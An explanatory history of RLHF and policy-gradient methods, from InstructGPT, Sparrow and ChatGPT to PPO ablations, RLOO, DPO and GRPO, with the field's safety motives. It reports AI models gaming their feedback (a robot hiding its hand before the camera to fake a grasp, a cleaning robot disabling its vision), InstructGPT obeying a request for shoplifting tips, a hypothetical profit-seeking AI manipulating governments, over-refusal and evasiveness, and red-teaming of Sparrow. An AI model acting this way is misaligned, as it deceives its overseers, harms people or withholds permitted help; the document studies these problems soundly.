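Ouyang's group reported that InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the instruction asked for respect. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3 when asked for toxic output. It had learned to do what people asked, whether or not that was harmless. Human graders rated the supervised model the least toxic, but they also liked its completions least, possibly because it wrote very short or broken ones.

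InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3. The tests compared the probabilities a model gave to two versions of a sentence, such as one with "he" and one with "she", and counted any strong preference as bias. When InstructGPT was told to be respectful, its preferences became stronger, although not always in the direction of a stereotype.

### Mistakes and the question of whose preferences

InstructGPT often accepted false assumptions in questions. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories from "experts". It also hedged too much. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it began by saying that nobody could predict this accurately. The researchers suspected that their instructions had caused the hedging, since they had told labellers to reward answers that admit uncertainty.

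OpenAI's researchers considered InstructGPT's greatest limitation to be that it usually obeyed even harmful instructions. It answered a question about stealing from a grocery store with a paragraph of tips, including how to bribe or threaten an employee. GPT-3 responded to the same prompt with a list of similar questions. Labellers had put helpfulness first in training, which made InstructGPT more obedient but also easier to misuse.

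Ouyang and colleagues were explicit that they had not trained the models on "human values". They listed four groups whose preferences had shaped the result:

- The labellers, who wrote and ranked the answers. Of the 19 who replied to a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35.
- The researchers, who wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases.
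- OpenAI's customers, who supplied the prompts. Their interests can differ from those of their own users, for instance if a company wants people to spend as long as possible on its site.
- The people OpenAI had admitted from its waiting list. OpenAI's employees had supplied the first names on it, so it leaned towards their own contacts.

Labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, plus or minus 1.5 percentage points. To save money, the researchers usually had only one person label each comparison, so the data seldom recorded disagreements. A reward model trained this way learns something like an average preference, and the researchers noted that this may be wrong when, for example, a text mainly affects a minority group.

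The researchers did check whether the models had merely learned the habits of particular labellers. A separate group of labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. In another test, the researchers divided the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four of them at a time. These models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. The models therefore generalised well to similar people, but the new labellers came from the same two companies as the old ones, so the results are weak evidence about the wider public.

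### Anthropic's assistants and DeepMind's Sparrow

Other laboratories were working on general-purpose assistants at the same time. OpenAI took its standard of "helpful, honest and harmless" from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, which Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic published in December 2021. They did not yet use reinforcement learning. They put a long series of sample conversations with a considerate assistant before the user's question, then trained the model to behave the same way without them. They also compared ways of learning to judge answers, and found that training on rankings worked much better than imitation when answers differed in degree, but about as well when an answer was simply right or wrong.

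In April 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Like OpenAI, they used a reward model, PPO and a KL penalty relative to a reference model, with models of up to 52 billion parameters. Their method differed from InstructGPT's in three main ways. They started from a model trained on sample conversations instead of collecting written answers from labellers. They updated the reward model and policy about once a week, using people's choices between the latest models' replies. They also trained for harmlessness directly, by asking people to provoke the model into harmful replies and mark the worse of two.

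The last change brought out the conflict that OpenAI had postponed. A model can avoid harm by refusing to engage, and Bai's group found that training for harmlessness could make its models evasive. On academic tests, the group's small models got worse, but its models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better. The two groups used different models and tests, so this does not contradict OpenAI's results, but it suggests that an alignment tax is not inevitable.

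DeepMind's Sparrow, which Amelia Glaese and colleagues described in September 2022, replaced the general idea of harmlessness with 23 specific rules, such as not making threats and not claiming to be human. In some conversations, people chose the best of several replies, and in others they tried to trick Sparrow into breaking one rule. The researchers trained one reward model on the preferences and another on the rule violations. Asking about one rule at a time shows why people dislike a reply, which a ranking does not. Like WebGPT, Sparrow could search the web and show its evidence, which supported its answers to factual questions 78% of the time. People who tried to make it break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations.

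Sparrow was trained with A2C, the algorithm used for the Atari games in 2017, instead of PPO. All three laboratories trained a reward model on human comparisons, but they did not all use the same algorithm to maximise the reward.

### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

In its January 2022 announcement, OpenAI described RLHF as its core technique and said that InstructGPT models were now the default for customers. It added in a footnote that the deployed models used a "similar but slightly different" training method. Many readers missed the footnote. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a widely read forum post, originally blamed RLHF for the strangely repetitive answers of one of these models, text-davinci-002. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, the same writer reported discussing this with dozens of people over several months, none of whom objected that the model had not been trained with RLHF.

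OpenAI settled the matter late in 2022 with an index of its models. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) and *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) repeat the index's descriptions. A copy of the index on cfanz.cn includes the entry for the first model in the table.

| Model | Training |
|---|---|
| davinci-instruct-beta | Supervised, the closest match to the paper's 175-billion-parameter supervised model |
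| text-davinci-001 | Supervised ("FeedME") |
| text-davinci-002 | Supervised ("FeedME"), starting from a model trained on text and code |
| text-davinci-003 | Reward model and PPO |

FeedME, short for "Feedback Made Easy", trains a model to imitate written demonstrations, as well as model-generated answers that labellers scored 7 out of 7. It uses human judgements to select the training data, but no reward model or reinforcement learning. The copy of the index also lists no model on OpenAI's interface that closely matches the paper's 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT. So for most of 2022, customers used different models from the ones that produced the paper's main results.

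RLHF may still have influenced the deployed models indirectly. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, Leike said the top-rated answers came from a mix of previously trained models. If some of those models were trained with PPO, FeedME would have passed on part of their behaviour by imitation.

OpenAI released text-davinci-003 on 28 November 2022, the same week as ChatGPT, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*. It was the first model on OpenAI's API that the company listed as trained with PPO. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* called it "a true reinforcement learning with human feedback (RLHF) model", in contrast to text-davinci-002.

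ChatGPT followed on 30 November. OpenAI (2022) stated that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data. It started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early that year. For the supervised stage, human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it converted into dialogue.

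To collect data for the reward model, OpenAI had trainers talk with the chatbot. It then picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives, and had trainers rank them. OpenAI fine-tuned the chatbot with PPO and repeated the process several times. The announcement didn't give the amount of data, the size of the models or the strength of the penalties, so nobody outside OpenAI could check how closely the method matched the one in the paper.

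OpenAI also connected some of ChatGPT's faults to this training. The chatbot sometimes gave plausible-sounding answers that were wrong or nonsensical, and reinforcement learning had no source of truth to correct them. Demonstrations could make this worse, because trainers write answers from their own knowledge, and the model may learn to give such answers without having that knowledge. Training the model to be more cautious made it refuse questions it could answer correctly. ChatGPT was also wordy and overused certain phrases, which OpenAI attributed partly to over-optimisation and partly to trainers preferring longer answers that looked more thorough.

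## Which parts of PPO do the work, 2018 to 2026

By the end of 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic had both trained assistants with PPO, and it became the standard algorithm for RLHF. The 2017 PPO paper presented clipping as its main idea, but a working PPO program also contains many choices the paper hardly mentions. Researchers tested which of these parts mattered, first on simulated robots and later on language models.

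### Seeds, software and network size

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) showed that an apparent difference between two such algorithms may come from random seeds alone. They ran TRPO ten times on the simulated cheetah, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). OpenAI's 2017 tests of clipping had used three runs per task, fewer than in either group.

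They also compared published versions of the same algorithm. The table gives average final scores over five runs.

| Program | Hopper | Cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO (Schulman's group, 2015) | 2,674 | 1,939 |
| TRPO (Duan's group, 2016) | 1,303 | 834 |
| TRPO (OpenAI, 2017) | 2,828 | 205 |
| PPO (OpenAI, 2017) | 2,790 | 2,201 |

On the cheetah task, PPO scored more than ten times as much as OpenAI's own version of TRPO, but only 14% more than the 2015 version, a difference within the noise.

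PPO was also sensitive to the size of the policy network. When Henderson's group replaced two layers of 64 units with layers of 400 and 300, PPO's score on the hopper fell from 2,790 to 61. The clipping range was the same, but the average KL divergence of an update was about 34 times as large. TRPO, which limits the KL divergence directly, scored about the same on the hopper with either network.

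### Nine choices outside the algorithm

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues at MIT (2018) then tested whether PPO and TRPO work for the reasons their theory gives. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, they calculated gradients for a simulated humanoid from ten million time steps and treated the result as the true gradient. Estimates from about 2,000 time steps, the amount a normal update uses, correlated poorly with the true gradient, and sometimes the correlation was zero or negative, yet the policies kept improving.

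The critic's estimates for the two-legged walker differed from the true values by about 50%, although the critic fitted its training targets well. Even this poor critic helped, since programs without any baseline earned little more than a tenth as much reward. Late in training, steps that raised the surrogate objective often lowered the true reward. With far more data, this problem mostly disappeared for TRPO but not for PPO.

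Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine choices in OpenAI's PPO code that the PPO paper either left out or mentioned only in passing. The code rescales rewards and observations and clips extreme values of both. It starts both networks from specially scaled random weights, uses tanh activations, gradually lowers the learning rate and caps the total size of each gradient. It also clips changes in the critic's estimates, much as PPO clips the policy's ratios. None of these choices is specific to PPO, so the researchers could add most of them to TRPO or remove them from PPO. They trained at least 80 agents for each figure in the table.

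| Algorithm | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the extra choices | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with them | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with them, but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Standard PPO beats plain TRPO by 18% to 38%. When both use the extra implementation choices, PPO's lead shrinks to 8% on the walker and 2% on the hopper, and TRPO is well ahead on the humanoid. Most of PPO's apparent advantage on these tasks therefore came from the surrounding code.

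The last row is harder to interpret. In OpenAI's 2017 tests, PPO without clipping did worse on average than a random policy, but here it beat clipped PPO without the extra choices on all three tasks. Engstrom's group had searched for the combination of choices that worked best for the unclipped version, which gave it an advantage. The search settled on learning rates between four and eight times lower than those for standard PPO, and the smaller steps may have served the same purpose as clipping.

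### Ratios outside the band

The MIT group also measured whether clipping keeps the new policy close to the old one. On the humanoid task, the largest probability ratio in a batch repeatedly exceeded the limit of 1.2. The average KL divergence stayed below 0.07 nats, the limit they had set for TRPO, but it changed differently over training with and without the extra implementation choices. Clipping has no effect on the first gradient step, so the learning rate and the steepness of the objective determine the size of that step. If the step moves a good action's ratio past 1.2, that sample then contributes no gradient to bring the ratio back.

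*Simple Policy Optimization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that ratios can reach 40 in some tasks, and repeats a proof that the KL divergence has no upper limit even when the ratio stays in the band. Suppose there are three equally likely actions and the program samples the first. The new policy leaves the first action's probability at one third, so its ratio is exactly 1, but cuts the second's to one in a million and adds the difference to the third's. The KL divergence is then about 4 nats, and it grows without limit as the second action's probability approaches zero. Such a large divergence is less likely to go undetected in a large batch, because other samples will include the second action.

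Their remedy replaces clipping with a penalty:

$$r_t\,\hat A_t - \frac{|\hat A_t|}{2\epsilon}\,(r_t - 1)^2$$

With an advantage of +2 and ε = 0.2, this expression is highest at a ratio of 1.2. At a ratio of 1.3, its slope is −1, which pushes the ratio back down, whereas PPO's clipped objective is flat there. Xie's group reported better results than PPO, especially with very deep networks.

In *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024), Tan, Toledo and colleagues looked at the length of the whole update instead. They tuned PPO with 600 trials on each of 14 tasks, then multiplied every complete update by a constant. This improved scores by 5% to 10% on two of their three sets of tasks and had no effect on the third. So even after heavy tuning, PPO's inner loop does not always produce an update of the best length.

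### A quarter of a million training runs

The largest of these studies was more favourable to PPO. For *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) built one program with more than 50 adjustable choices and trained over 250,000 policies on five simulated robots. Because choices interact, they varied related ones together at random. They compared the 95th percentile of the scores for each option, which is roughly the best score someone could expect after trying 20 settings.

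PPO's clipped objective was the best of the six objectives on four of the five robots and among the best on the fifth, the cheetah. With the best settings for each objective, it still led on the two hardest robots. The plain policy gradient was among the worst, probably because it cannot handle several passes over the same data.

Some of the other choices mattered a great deal. Starting the policy's last layer with much smaller weights raised humanoid scores by 66%. Rescaling observations was essential on every robot except the hopper. Clipping the critic's estimates, one of the nine choices in OpenAI's code, made results worse at every setting.

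These results fit with Engstrom's better than they first appear to, because Andrychowicz and colleagues did not test TRPO, and Engstrom's comparison did not include five of the six objectives they tested. The two studies suggest that a program that reuses its data needs some limit on its steps, and that a KL limit or a sufficiently low learning rate can work as well as clipping, although clipping takes the least effort to get working.

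### Rebuilding the summarisation project

Language models are different because training starts from a network that already writes well. In 2024, Shengyi Huang and colleagues at Hugging Face and elsewhere rebuilt OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project with open models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each size four times, using one learning rate for all three stages, and listed 25 details that another team would need to get right.

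Several of these details concern the end of the text. The reward model learns to give a meaningful score only at the token that marks the end of a summary, so the program gives any summary without that token a fixed score of −1. Many programs use the same token to mark the end of a text and to fill unused space. Training then ignores the token in both uses, so the model never learns to stop.

The researchers switched off dropout, as OpenAI had done in 2019, because it would make PPO's probability ratios differ from 1 before the policy had changed. Dropout had already been a problem for TRPO.

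PPO worked, and it worked better with larger models. GPT-3.5, the judge, preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human references nearly 80% of the time. The PPO models also beat the supervised models when their summaries were of similar length. But two of the four runs with the smallest model ended with KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats from the supervised model. Their reward was higher than that of the other runs, even after the reference KL penalty, but the judge preferred their summaries to the references less than 20% of the time. One of the two wrote whole sentences without spaces between the words. All of these runs used the usual clipping range of 0.2, so clipping did not prevent reward over-optimisation.

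### REINFORCE from a strong start

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues at Cohere (2024) argued in *Back to Basics* that most of PPO's machinery is unnecessary for language models. They pointed out that earlier failures of REINFORCE on text had started from weak or untrained networks. A fine-tuned language model has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, but at each point in an answer it gives nearly all the probability to a few of them. Its updates are therefore much less noisy and are unlikely to be large enough to damage the model.

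The researchers removed PPO's parts one at a time. Each time they lowered λ in generalised advantage estimation, from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0, PPO relied more on the critic and the reward fell. Clipping took effect less than 5% of the time on average, and removing it slightly improved the reward. Clipping was also rare in Hugging Face's reproduction of the 2019 code.

They also questioned the treatment of each token as a separate action, since the reward model scores only the complete answer. Their version of REINFORCE therefore treats the answer as one action and subtracts the average of past rewards as the baseline. A better baseline comes from sampling k answers to the same prompt and comparing each with the average of the others. This method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), uses the update

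$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left[R(y_i) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R(y_j)\right]\nabla\ln\pi(y_i|x)$$

where R is the reward after the reference KL penalty. It needs no critic, so training requires three networks instead of four.

The next table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's output to a reference answer. The summaries came from the Reddit task and the dialogue from Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless replies. The team started from Pythia and Llama models with about 7 billion parameters each.

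| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| Imitating the best of four answers | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| REINFORCE with an average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

The second row shows RAFT, a method in which the model writes four answers to each prompt and trains to imitate the one with the highest reward. RLOO also learns from the other three. RLOO with two answers per prompt roughly matched or beat RAFT with four, and it lost less reward when the researchers added noise to the scores.

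PPO's results here look suspiciously poor. In the dialogue test with Llama, PPO's replies averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO. On summaries, Hugging Face's best PPO run reached a win rate of nearly 80% with the same 6.9-billion-parameter starting model and data, although its judge was GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4. Ahmadian and colleagues did not collect human judgements or study over-optimisation. Their experiments are strong evidence that REINFORCE is good enough for this job, but weaker evidence that PPO is worse.

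### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues had already proposed a more drastic simplification in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The method, known as DPO, trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model and without generating new answers. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a reference KL penalty. For that policy, the probability of an answer is proportional to ρ(y|x)e^(r/β), where ρ is the reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation.

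First, solve the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)} + \beta\ln Z(x)$$

Any policy can therefore be read as the best policy for some reward. The term Z(x), which makes the probabilities add up to 1, would require a sum over all possible answers and is impossible to calculate. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. This leaves a loss that contains nothing but the probabilities of the two answers:

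$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\rho(y_w|x)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\rho(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

As before, y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the other one. For each pair, the program divides the probability the policy gives each answer by the probability the reference model gives it, then takes a gradient step that increases the ratio for y_w relative to the ratio for y_l. This is ordinary supervised training on a fixed dataset, with two networks in memory.

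Rafailov's group reported that DPO performed at least as well as PPO-based methods, with almost no tuning. Developers soon used it to train models including Zephyr, Tulu and Mixtral, according to Hugging Face.

The drawback is that the policy's own probabilities have to represent the reward. To predict a 73% preference, a reward model only needs to give two scores that differ by 1. With the β of 0.05 that Hugging Face used, DPO needs the two logarithms to differ by 1/0.05 = 20 nats, which means making the preferred answer about 500 million times as likely relative to the other one. At all three model sizes, DPO was less accurate than an ordinary reward model at predicting people's choices on new pairs, even though both were trained on the same comparisons in the same order. The researchers suspected that the difficulty of representing the reward through probabilities was one reason.

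They also noticed that DPO usually lowered the scores of both answers in a pair. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model.

In the comparison by Ahmadian's team, PPO narrowly beat DPO on summaries, 67.6% to 66.6%. On dialogue, DPO won by 39.0% to 29.2% with Pythia and by 61.9% to 32.0% with Llama. Length may explain much of the gap with Llama, because the model trained with DPO wrote 104 tokens on average and the one trained with PPO wrote 16.5. RLOO beat DPO in all three tests. This study is therefore evidence for reinforcement learning over DPO, but not for PPO in particular.

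DPO also learns only from answers that have been compared with other answers, whereas a reward model or a program that checks solutions can score new answers.

### Group relative policy optimisation

The second simplification, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), keeps reinforcement learning but removes the critic. Shao and colleagues introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a project by the Chinese company DeepSeek to train a model for mathematics. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that a critic is typically as large as the policy, and *SignalReasoner* (2026) estimates that training one roughly doubles the memory required. Instead of using a critic, GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares their rewards, much as TRPO's vine scheme compared several actions from one state.

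*Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, gives the advantage of answer i in a group of G answers as

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

Suppose a model writes four answers to a mathematics problem, and only the first is correct. A program gives the first answer a score of 1 and the other three a score of 0.

1. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.
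2. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73. Each wrong answer has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.
3. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, because there is no critic to tell them apart.
4. The program uses these advantages in PPO's clipped objective, with a separate probability ratio for each token.

RLOO would give the same four answers advantages of 1 and −1/3, so within one group the two methods differ only in scale. Between groups, dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to a rare success on a hard problem. If one answer in 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.87. If the answers are all correct or all wrong, there is no difference to learn from. Because of the division, multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the advantages, which makes it easier to reuse the same settings on another task.

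The original GRPO also keeps the reference KL penalty, but puts it directly into the objective instead of subtracting it from the reward at each token.

### Checkable rewards and wider clipping

DeepSeek used GRPO again for DeepSeek-R1, its 2025 reasoning model. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes the algorithm's popularity to its efficiency and to that model's success. When reasoning models are trained this way, a program often checks whether the answer is right, so the reward no longer has to come from a model of human judgement. The approach spread from mathematics to software. In SWE-RL, described in *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the reward came from comparing the model's proposed repair with the one programmers had made.

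Yu and colleagues changed several parts of GRPO in a 2025 variant called DAPO. *Reasoning Curriculum* uses this variant, with correctness as the only reward, and spells out the changes:

- The clipping range has separate lower and upper limits, with more room above, so that an unusual but useful token can become common sooner.
- The program keeps only problems for which the group contains at least one correct and one incorrect answer.
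- Each token counts equally. The usual GRPO formula first averages over the tokens in each answer, so a token in a 1,000-token answer has a tenth of the weight of a token in a 100-token answer.
- There is no reference KL penalty, which leaves the policy free to move further from its starting point.

*AgentMath* (2025), which trains a model to use tools while solving mathematics problems, also raises the upper clipping limit and drops the reference penalty. *Harder Is Better* (2026) credits removing the penalty and weighting tokens equally with improving GRPO. The table shows what three published recipes kept from PPO and the early work on RLHF.

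| | InstructGPT (2022) | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability ratio | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clipping | Equal limits | Equal limits | More room above |
| Baseline | Critic | Group average | Group average |
| Reference KL penalty | In the reward | In the objective | None |

The ratio and some form of clipping have lasted longest, although Ahmadian's team found that clipping made almost no difference in experiments on short answers and human preferences, where the policy changed slowly between rounds. Training for long reasoning may move the ratio further from 1, especially with many gradient steps on each batch. The reference penalty is less necessary when a program checks the answers.

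### Back to TRPO's bound

Recent work has also returned to the question that clipping was meant to settle, namely how to measure the distance between the old and new policies. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*, start from the identity

$$D_{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{old}}\big[\,|r(a) - 1|\,\big]$$

where r is the probability ratio. The total variation distance in TRPO's bound is therefore half the average distance of the ratio from 1. PPO limits that distance for each sampled token separately, which amounts to estimating an average from a single example.

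For language models this can be badly misleading. If a token's probability rises from 1% to 2%, its ratio is 2, far outside the clipping range, so PPO stops the change even though a shift of one percentage point is harmless. If another token rises from 80% to 95%, its ratio is only 1.19, which is inside the range, so PPO allows a shift of fifteen percentage points.

DAPO's wider upper limit is roughly what a limit on the logarithm of the ratio would give. If the logarithm can move by 0.23 in either direction, the ratio stays between about 0.8 and 1.26. DPPO, which Qi and colleagues proposed in 2026, limits the change in the token's probability itself, so it would permit the first change above and restrict the second. Cai's group weights a measure of the ratio's change by the token's old probability. Across eight sets of competition problems, their best version, based on KL divergence, had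 average scores 50% higher in mathematics and 14% higher in coding than ordinary clipping.

The bound is still far too loose to set a step size. Cai and colleagues state it with a discount γ below 1, but RLHF normally does not discount. Without discounting, adding up the same errors as in the TRPO proof gives a finite penalty of 2T(T − 1)εα² for an answer of T tokens, where α is the largest total variation distance at any token and ε is the largest advantage. With 1,000 tokens and ε = 1, a surrogate gain of 0.1 would outweigh this penalty only if α were below about 0.0002.

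The bound is still useful because it applies to any two policies, whatever makes them differ. Large training systems often use one program to generate answers quickly and another to calculate gradients. If the two compute slightly different probabilities from the same parameters, the ratio is not exactly 1 even before the first update, as with dropout. The old policy in the bound is then the one that produced the text, and the mismatch uses up part of the permitted distance before training begins.

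A related difference appears when developers compress a finished model so that it needs less computation to run. In *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that removing 20% of the channels in one type of layer almost destroyed a trained agent's performance in a simulated online shop. They extended TRPO's bound to policies with random disturbances. An update improves the disturbed policy at least 90% of the time if the guaranteed average gain is at least three times the standard deviation of the gain across disturbances. Their algorithm adds noise to the network during training, with less in the channels where noise does the most harm, and updates the policy with PPO's clipped objective. The resulting agents kept more of their performance after compression.

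## Why the method was built, who gets credit and the dispute over its effects

The people who started research on RLHF were worried that advanced AI systems would pursue goals their designers had specified badly, and they had written about this before they ran any experiments. Much recent research aims instead to make training cheaper or more stable.

### The safety motive

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five research problems related to accidents in machine learning. Its running example was a robot that cleans offices. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can earn that reward by disabling its vision. A better reward would be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can spend hours on every training example. The paper called this problem *scalable oversight*.

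"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) proposed showing the program its true reward in only a small share of episodes and training a model to predict the reward in the rest. It suggested this was feasible partly because policy gradient methods with a good baseline already train a very similar network, the critic.

This part of the paper drew heavily on an informal essay by Paul Christiano, a co-author who was then a doctoral student at Berkeley. Another of his early essays contains most of the 2017 design, including a second model that learns to predict people's ratings. He also suggested comparing answers instead of scoring them, because scores would need constant adjustment as the system improved.

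In November 2016, Paul Christiano argued that powerful AI might come from existing methods such as deep reinforcement learning, without any new understanding of intelligence. Nobody would then know how to make it do what people want rather than maximise something easy to measure. His example was a reinforcement learning program that runs a company to maximise profit. It might make cheaper goods than its human competitors, but it might also manipulate governments and extort money. He saw no reason to wait for such systems before working on alignment, since most of the problem did not depend on their details.

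A person can judge a system only while they understand what it is doing. An amateur chess player, for example, may need hours to understand one move by a much better player, and eventually hours will not be enough. *Supervising AI Growth* (Davey, 2016) reported that Christiano's plan was for weaker AI systems to then do most of the work of evaluating stronger ones, with people overseeing the process. Christiano worried that this chain of evaluators might drift from human values, much as a large organisation can end up pursuing goals that people would not like.

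The announcements of June 2017 gave the same motive. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) presented the method as a step towards safe AI, because a goal function that is even slightly wrong can lead to dangerous behaviour. The researchers had also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip, and the resulting backflip was less elegant than the one learned from less than an hour of comparisons. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) stressed that a person who gives feedback throughout training can notice bad behaviour and correct it.

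OpenAI's announcement also described a failure that critics later saw as typical. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to fool the people whose judgement defined its goal. It put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, which solved the problem for this task.

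### Games first, then language

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had suggested an order for the experiments. The first would be a simple control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with the reward visible in a random 10% of episodes. Atari games would come next, and the program might work out the scoring from a few well-chosen requests for the reward, such as the points it got when an enemy ship blew up. If that worked with little enough data, people could supply the rewards for a harder task such as robot locomotion.

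Atari games and simulated robots were good for testing an idea about safety because they have a true score that researchers can hide from the program and use to check the result. Mistakes in them also do no harm. Reinforcement learning already worked on both, so a failure would probably be due to the feedback. Christiano considered starting with feedback generated by a program, but Dario Amodei, his manager at OpenAI, persuaded him that using people from the start would be more convincing.

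Christiano recalled that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought that training on human judgements would cost too much. They therefore took little interest in the harder question of what to do when people cannot judge the results. The 2017 experiments largely answered the objection about cost.

Language had been part of the plan from early on. The running example in Christiano's essay on feedback was a program that answers questions in ordinary English. In mid-2017, he and Alec Radford built a prototype with the recurrent networks of the time, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around then with a plan to go beyond RLHF through *debate*, in which AI systems argue with one another and a person judges the arguments, so the systems must be able to explain themselves in words. Irving built the larger team that fine-tuned GPT-2,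 and OpenAI said the work was meant to bring safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans".

### A small group of authors

The same few people wrote many of the papers that led to InstructGPT. The table shows six of them.

| | TRPO (2015) | Concrete Problems (2016) | Human comparisons (2017) | PPO (2017) | GPT-2 (2019) | Summaries (2020) | InstructGPT (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
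| John Schulman | Yes | Yes | | Yes | | | Yes |
| Paul Christiano | | Yes | Yes | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dario Amodei | | Yes | Yes | | Yes | Yes | |
| Jan Leike | | | Yes | | | | Yes |
| Alec Radford | | | | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Tom Brown | | | Yes | | Yes | | |

Schulman, who worked on policy optimisation, and Christiano, who worked on human judgement, co-wrote a safety paper a year before PPO was published. The 2017 paper on human comparisons had six authors, three from OpenAI and three from DeepMind.

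Irving left for DeepMind and Christiano took over his language team, which went on to do the 2020 summarisation project. Ryan Lowe led the effort to apply the results to OpenAI's products, and this became InstructGPT. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Leike, who had moved from DeepMind, replaced him. When Filan (2021) interviewed Christiano that December, he was at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit.

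Amodei and Brown also left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021, which helps explain why its first assistant used such a similar method. Leike and Schulman joined Anthropic in 2024, but Schulman left in early 2025.

### Who gets the credit

By 2017, academic researchers had already published most of the basic loop. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as the one from Akrour's group, and that their way of asking for feedback closely followed the clip comparisons used by Wilson's group.

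The 2017 researchers said the scale of their work was new. Akrour's continuous tasks had four degrees of freedom and relied on features chosen by hand, while the 2017 robots had dozens of degrees of freedom and the Atari programs used no hand-made features. The 2017 paper included one simple balancing task to represent the difficulty of earlier work. The researchers collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group but needed less than ten times as much human time, because their clips were short. They also used real people instead of simulated experts.

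This was a fair description of their contribution. Christiano's group made the method work on problems where nobody had before, but it did not invent learning a reward from preferences or claim to have done so.

Later histories divide the credit differently depending on where they begin. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) starts with a 1662 book on logic that advised readers to weigh how good an outcome is against how likely it is. It then follows two traditions, one that tried to measure human preferences and one that tried to control machines. For early RLHF, it cites both the 2017 paper and a survey from the same year by Wirth, Akrour and others, and so gives the older academic field some of the credit.

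They give less credit to earlier work on language. Their account of RLHF for language models starts with Leike and colleagues' 2018 proposal for reward modelling as a research programme, then goes straight to GPT-2. It leaves out the reward models that Kreutzer's group trained for translation in 2018 and Böhm's group trained for summaries in 2019. The starting point is also questionable, since OpenAI's first language prototype came more than a year before Leike's proposal.

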